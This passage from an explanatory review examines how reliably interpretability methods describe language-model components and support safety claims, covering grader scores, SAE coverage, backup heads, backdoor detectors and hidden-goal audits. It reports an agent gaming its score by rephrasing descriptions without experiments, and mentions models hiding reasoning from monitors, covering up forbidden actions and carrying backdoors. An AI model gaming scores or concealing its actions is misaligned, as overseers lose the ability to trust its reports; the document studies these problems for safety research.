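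There is some evidence that graders judge descriptions reasonably well. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. But the raters judged how well a description fitted the passages they were shown, so they had little opportunity to notice if it was too broad.

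In earlier experiments, EleutherAI had found that graders in the fuzzing test were very bad at recognising wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. Five of every seven passages were marked correctly, so a grader that approved everything would have been right 71% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, EleutherAI averaged the accuracy on correctly marked passages with the accuracy on wrongly marked ones, which gives such a grader 50%.

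van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature gets the same score twice. They kept the grader fixed and changed one other part of the procedure at a time. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and a value near 0 means that one score reveals nothing about the next. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

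| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a description hardly changes its simulation or detection score, which suggests that the grader responds to the meaning in those two tests. Rewording does change the fuzzing score. Choosing different example texts from the same source changes all three scores a great deal, although the descriptions remain very similar. Much of the error therefore comes from the sample of texts rather than the grader's reading of the description.

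Scores averaged over many features are steadier than scores for individual features. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four sources of text. But the ten features with the highest detection or simulation scores on one random sample were hardly more likely than any others to be in the top ten on the next. A researcher can use such scores to estimate how good a whole set of descriptions is, but not to pick the best ones.

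High scores don't show that the features themselves are meaningful, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose directions or activation patterns were held at or near random values during training. The fully trained SAEs reached 0.90 on a standard interpretability score, and the others reached 0.87.

Descriptions that people wrote with care provide the clearest evidence of grader error. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne first reviewed 50 descriptions from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, and rejected 19. Seven covered the wrong range of texts, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read. Interpretability researchers then wrote their own descriptions after testing prompts and strengthening the features.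 On the 27 features that had scores for every method, these descriptions averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's.

Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the human descriptions better, but by criteria they had chosen themselves. More persuasive evidence comes from one feature, which Delphi described as "The phrase 'so far'". That description scored 97.5%, while the human description, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. The human description includes everything in Delphi's, and the two extra phrases are too rare to cause many false alarms even if they are wrong. The longer description apparently led the grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make mistakes.

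Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent that could run experiments on the target model and revise its descriptions. As they improved its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's, because those scored well. The agent rephrased its description of one feature 45 times for a gain of two percentage points, without running another experiment. It also rarely tested what a feature does to the output, because that didn't count toward the score. A simple script did better than both the agent and Delphi by trying several styles of description and keeping the one with the highest score.

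## From descriptions of parts to claims about the whole model

Suppose a company puts a password in a chatbot's hidden instructions and wants to prove that the chatbot will never reveal it. Test conversations can't prove this, because the next user may try something new. In principle, the company could argue from descriptions of the chatbot's components. It would need true descriptions of all the computation that could lead the chatbot to reveal the password. It would also need to know how the components work together, and all of this would have to hold for every possible input. An explainer may be unreliable or misreport what it reads, but the argument would have gaps even if every explainer were honest.

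### Computation outside the descriptions

SAE features account for only the part of an activation that the SAE reconstructs. Researchers call the rest dark matter, and Shi and colleagues warn that published figures for it measure different things. The table shows how much the figures vary even for the same SAE.

| Target model | What the figure measures | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | all variance | 0.04% |
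| Qwen-2.5-7B | variance outside one dominant direction | 33% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 0 | all variance, on task prompts | 6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | all variance, on task prompts | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | all variance | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | loss score | 1% |

The Qwen figures come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A few enormous activations put nearly all of the model's variance along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. If this direction held 99.9% of the variance, an SAE could miss a third of the rest and still explain 99.97% of the total. Across all the models in the study, SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

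For layer 12 of Gemma, Neuronpedia reports a loss of 2.94 for the normal model, 3.05 when the SAE's output replaces the layer's activations, and 12.44 when the activations are removed. The loss score is (12.44 − 3.05)/(12.44 − 2.94), or 0.99. The score is so high because removing the activations ruins the model, so almost any replacement looks good by comparison. The damage looks far greater when measured in lost computing power, as it did for GPT-4. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that the best SAEs of the time lost a factor of at least ten, and perhaps a hundred, in computing power. Another researcher, Leo Gao, agreed that loss scores are misleadingly high.

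The unexplained part may have nothing to do with passwords, but the company would have to show that, and experiments often leave the question open. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the source of the 6% and 53% figures, calculates the unexplained part for each prompt and adds it back to keep the model's outputs the same. This is a sensible way to study features, but the model still uses information that no feature describes. Larger dictionaries may not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and co-workers whose error curve levels off above zero, for reasons the study does not settle.

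Neurons avoid this problem, because together they produce the whole output of a feed-forward block. Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's project to explain neurons and now works at the company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are also much easier to understand than researchers had thought. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or its negative activations) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

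If these estimates are right, the feed-forward blocks are much better covered than the SAE figures indicate. But a model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2% is 40,000 poles. As Cammarata notes, the percentages also depend on how many weak activations an auditor counts.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) replied that researchers took up interpretability partly to predict how models would behave in unexpected situations, so it matters which prompts they examine. For example, Goodfire had found that deleting the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, but this average could hide a rare prompt on which the weak activations determine the answer.

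### How the parts combine

One component of the chatbot might detect requests for the password, and another might detect users who say they are administrators. Both descriptions could be true of a chatbot that gives the password only to administrators and of one that gives it to everyone except administrators. The two chatbots would differ in how later layers combine the two components' outputs.

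Researchers can calculate some of these interactions. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. If the attention patterns are fixed, a transcoder feature's direct effect on a later feature is proportional to its own strength, so one number describes the connection. But attention patterns change with the text, so a connection measured in one conversation may differ in another.

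A component's effect also depends on which other components are working. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name. With all heads working, the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John" by 2.57. Removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest.

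To see why such backups are hard to find, suppose a main head contributes $x$ to the correct answer and a backup contributes $1 - x$. Normally $x$ is 1, so the backup contributes nothing and removing it has no effect. An irrelevant head would give the same result. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish the two. They therefore measure how much a head's effect grows after the main heads are gone:

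$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S,u}) - \mathcal{E}(z - z_u)$$

Here $z$ is the model's normal output, $z_u$ is its output without head $u$, $z_S$ is its output without the main heads, and $z_{S,u}$ is its output without the main heads or head $u$. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. The backup in the example scores 1 and the irrelevant head scores 0. On GPT-2 small, this method identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones.

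In the example, the backup follows the same formula, $1 - x$, before and after the main head is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that real compensation works this way, and that nothing switches on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then changed the strength $\lambda$ of these neurons' signal in steps from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it no longer favours either answer, to −1, the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later neuron or direction followed a straight line:

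$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

The backup in the example has $a = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Some neurons that promote or suppress words about truth worked against the correct answer in the intact model. A description based on those words could be accurate without revealing this effect.

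This partly helps the company, because it could measure a fixed slope in advance. Ahmad and colleagues could also rank the sizes of the slopes fairly well from the weights alone, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But this calculation doesn't give a slope's sign, so it doesn't show whether a neuron would resist a change or amplify it. The straight line also holds only over the signal's normal range.

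One rule may not cover every way a model responds when heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M, one at a time. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the predicted token gradually stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the ten heads to these later heads also reduced the suppression, but it did not make the backup heads contribute more. The backup heads apparently react to changes that reach them by other routes.

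Even removing many relevant features at once may not remove a behaviour. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small with the same kind of sentence and found 15 features that each responded strongly to a particular name. Removing one lowered the margin for its name by about 0.7, so the features did affect the answer. But with all 15 removed, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. The 15 features explained only 31% of the variance, while the full SAE explained 99.7%. Similarly, if a company found and deleted 15 "password" features, the chatbot might still reveal the password.

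### Errors that add up

Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 components and each description has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 descriptions are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. For that chance to reach 95%, each description would need a 99.7% chance of being right.

Both starting figures are probably too favorable. Even for neurons with OpenAI's best-scoring explanations, only 64% of the strings that fit an explanation activated the neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that 10,700 to 31,100 SAE features per example had some estimated effect on the output, although most of these effects may be tiny.

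The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because one explainer usually writes all the descriptions and one kind of test checks them. The chance that all 20 are right could then be anything from 0 to 95%. It is 95% if the explainer always gets either all 20 right or all 20 wrong, and 0 if it always gets exactly one wrong. Shared causes of error make mistakes occur together, which raises the chance that all 20 are right. They also make the mistakes harder to notice, since the wrong descriptions may agree with one another.

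The explainer's average accuracy may also not apply to the behaviour in question. Suppose an explainer is right about 99% of easy components and 79% of hard ones, and four-fifths of the components are easy. Its average accuracy is then 95%. If errors are independent, all 20 descriptions would be right 82% of the time for a behaviour that used only easy components, but less than 1% of the time for one that used only hard ones. Rarely active components tend to be hard to explain, and a rare and dangerous behaviour would probably use them.

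The calculation is too strict in one respect, because the company doesn't need every description to be exact. If a description is "days of the week" but the neuron doesn't respond to "Thursday", the conclusion about passwords may still be correct.

### Looking for a component and not finding it

One confirmed example shows that a model contains a harmful mechanism. If a search finds nothing, either the mechanism doesn't exist or the search missed it. The SAE may have no feature for it, as when SAEs trained on web text mostly lacked a good feature for refusals. The feature may have a misleading label, or the mechanism may be inactive on every text the auditor tried, like the backup heads in intact GPT-2.

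A failed search is evidence that a mechanism is absent, and the evidence is stronger if the search was more likely to find the mechanism. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden mechanism, and the search would find such a mechanism 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, and we ignore false alarms, the chance falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.90), or about 4%. If the search would succeed only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%.

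Researchers can estimate the success rate by planting mechanisms in models and searching for them, but the estimate applies only to mechanisms that resemble the planted ones. It may not even apply to the same mechanism on other inputs. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the name features often activated as before, so a monitor would have continued to report them, but their effect on the answer became much weaker.

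### Rare problems and false alarms

Another problem with detectors is that most of what they flag can be false alarms when what they look for is rare. The weight oracle of Kabra and colleagues caught 94% of the simplest backdoors and flagged 20% of clean networks. If it did equally well on full-sized models, and one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, then among 100,000 models it would flag 94 of the 100 with backdoors and 19,980 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 0.5% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

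The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to less than 0.1% for half of the flagged models to be bad. Researchers would have to test more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Kabra and colleagues had 50 clean models in their test set.

The starting probability matters as much as the detector. If an auditor has other reasons to put the chance of a backdoor at 10%, a flag from the same detector raises it to 34%.

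A false-alarm rate can also depend on how a model was trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Its detector raised no false alarms on clean models trained with the usual settings, but it flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes fixed this, and the detector then flagged none of six clean models. Six models are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low, since a detector with a 30% rate would flag none of them about one time in eight.

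### Evidence short of a proof

These arguments count against using descriptions as proof, but most researchers use descriptions only to generate hypotheses. Munigety treats a feature that matches a concept as a candidate, and accepts it as a finding only when changing the feature changes the model's behaviour as predicted. With this kind of test, a wrong description wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise used independent methods to check hypotheses about Claude that came from natural language autoencoders.

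Access to a model's internals can also help auditors find a hidden goal. *paper highlights march 25* summarises a 2025 experiment in which teams tried to discover the hidden goal of a language model. The team that could only prompt the model failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analysing the training data and analysing SAE features worked best, while keyword searches worked only if the auditor knew what to look for. The researchers had trained the hidden goal into the model using synthetic documents, which probably made it easier to find than one that arose by accident.

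Several weak tests can be much stronger together. The table assumes that one model in 1,000 is bad, that each test flags 94% of bad models and 20% of clean ones, and that the tests' errors are independent. A model counts as suspicious only if every test flags it.

| Number of tests | Bad models caught | Clean models flagged | Flagged models that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 20% | 0.5% |
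| 2 | 88% | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 83% | 0.8% | 9% |
| 5 | 73% | 0.03% | 70% |

Requiring five such tests to agree would make a flag worth taking seriously, but it would miss about a quarter of the bad models. This again assumes that the tests make independent errors. An unusual learning rate could trigger every test that depends on the size of the weights, and five tests that fail together are no better than one. A weight reader, an activation oracle and a search of the training data are more likely to make different mistakes than three explainers trained on the same labels.

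An audit can be useful without proving anything. With the single test in the table, passing lowers the chance that a model is bad from one in 1,000 to about one in 13,000.

False alarms may also be cheap. Munigety imagines a company that uses a language model to draft replies to customers. 2% of the drafts contain an error, each missed error costs $50, and each false alarm costs $0.42. Without a monitor, the errors in 1,000 drafts would cost the company $1,000. A monitor with the weight oracle's error rates would miss 1.2 errors and raise 196 false alarms, for a total of about $142. The total for an SAE monitor was $8.96 in Munigety's own calculation. These prices are assumptions, and investigating a possible backdoor in a whole model would cost far more than rereading a draft reply.

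### What interpretability teams say they expect

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from the kind of complete account the company in the example would need. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, using experiments to measure progress. The first example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

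A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

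Lindsey's reasons are more about the need for such tools than their reliability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People may therefore learn less about what a model is doing by reading what it writes, so even imperfect readings of its activations become more valuable. Anthropic also has incidents to explain, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator knows what the model did and on which input, so they can focus on the components that were active at the time.

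Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding whole networks. His working hypothesis is that researchers can study neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments at large scale to test the explanations.
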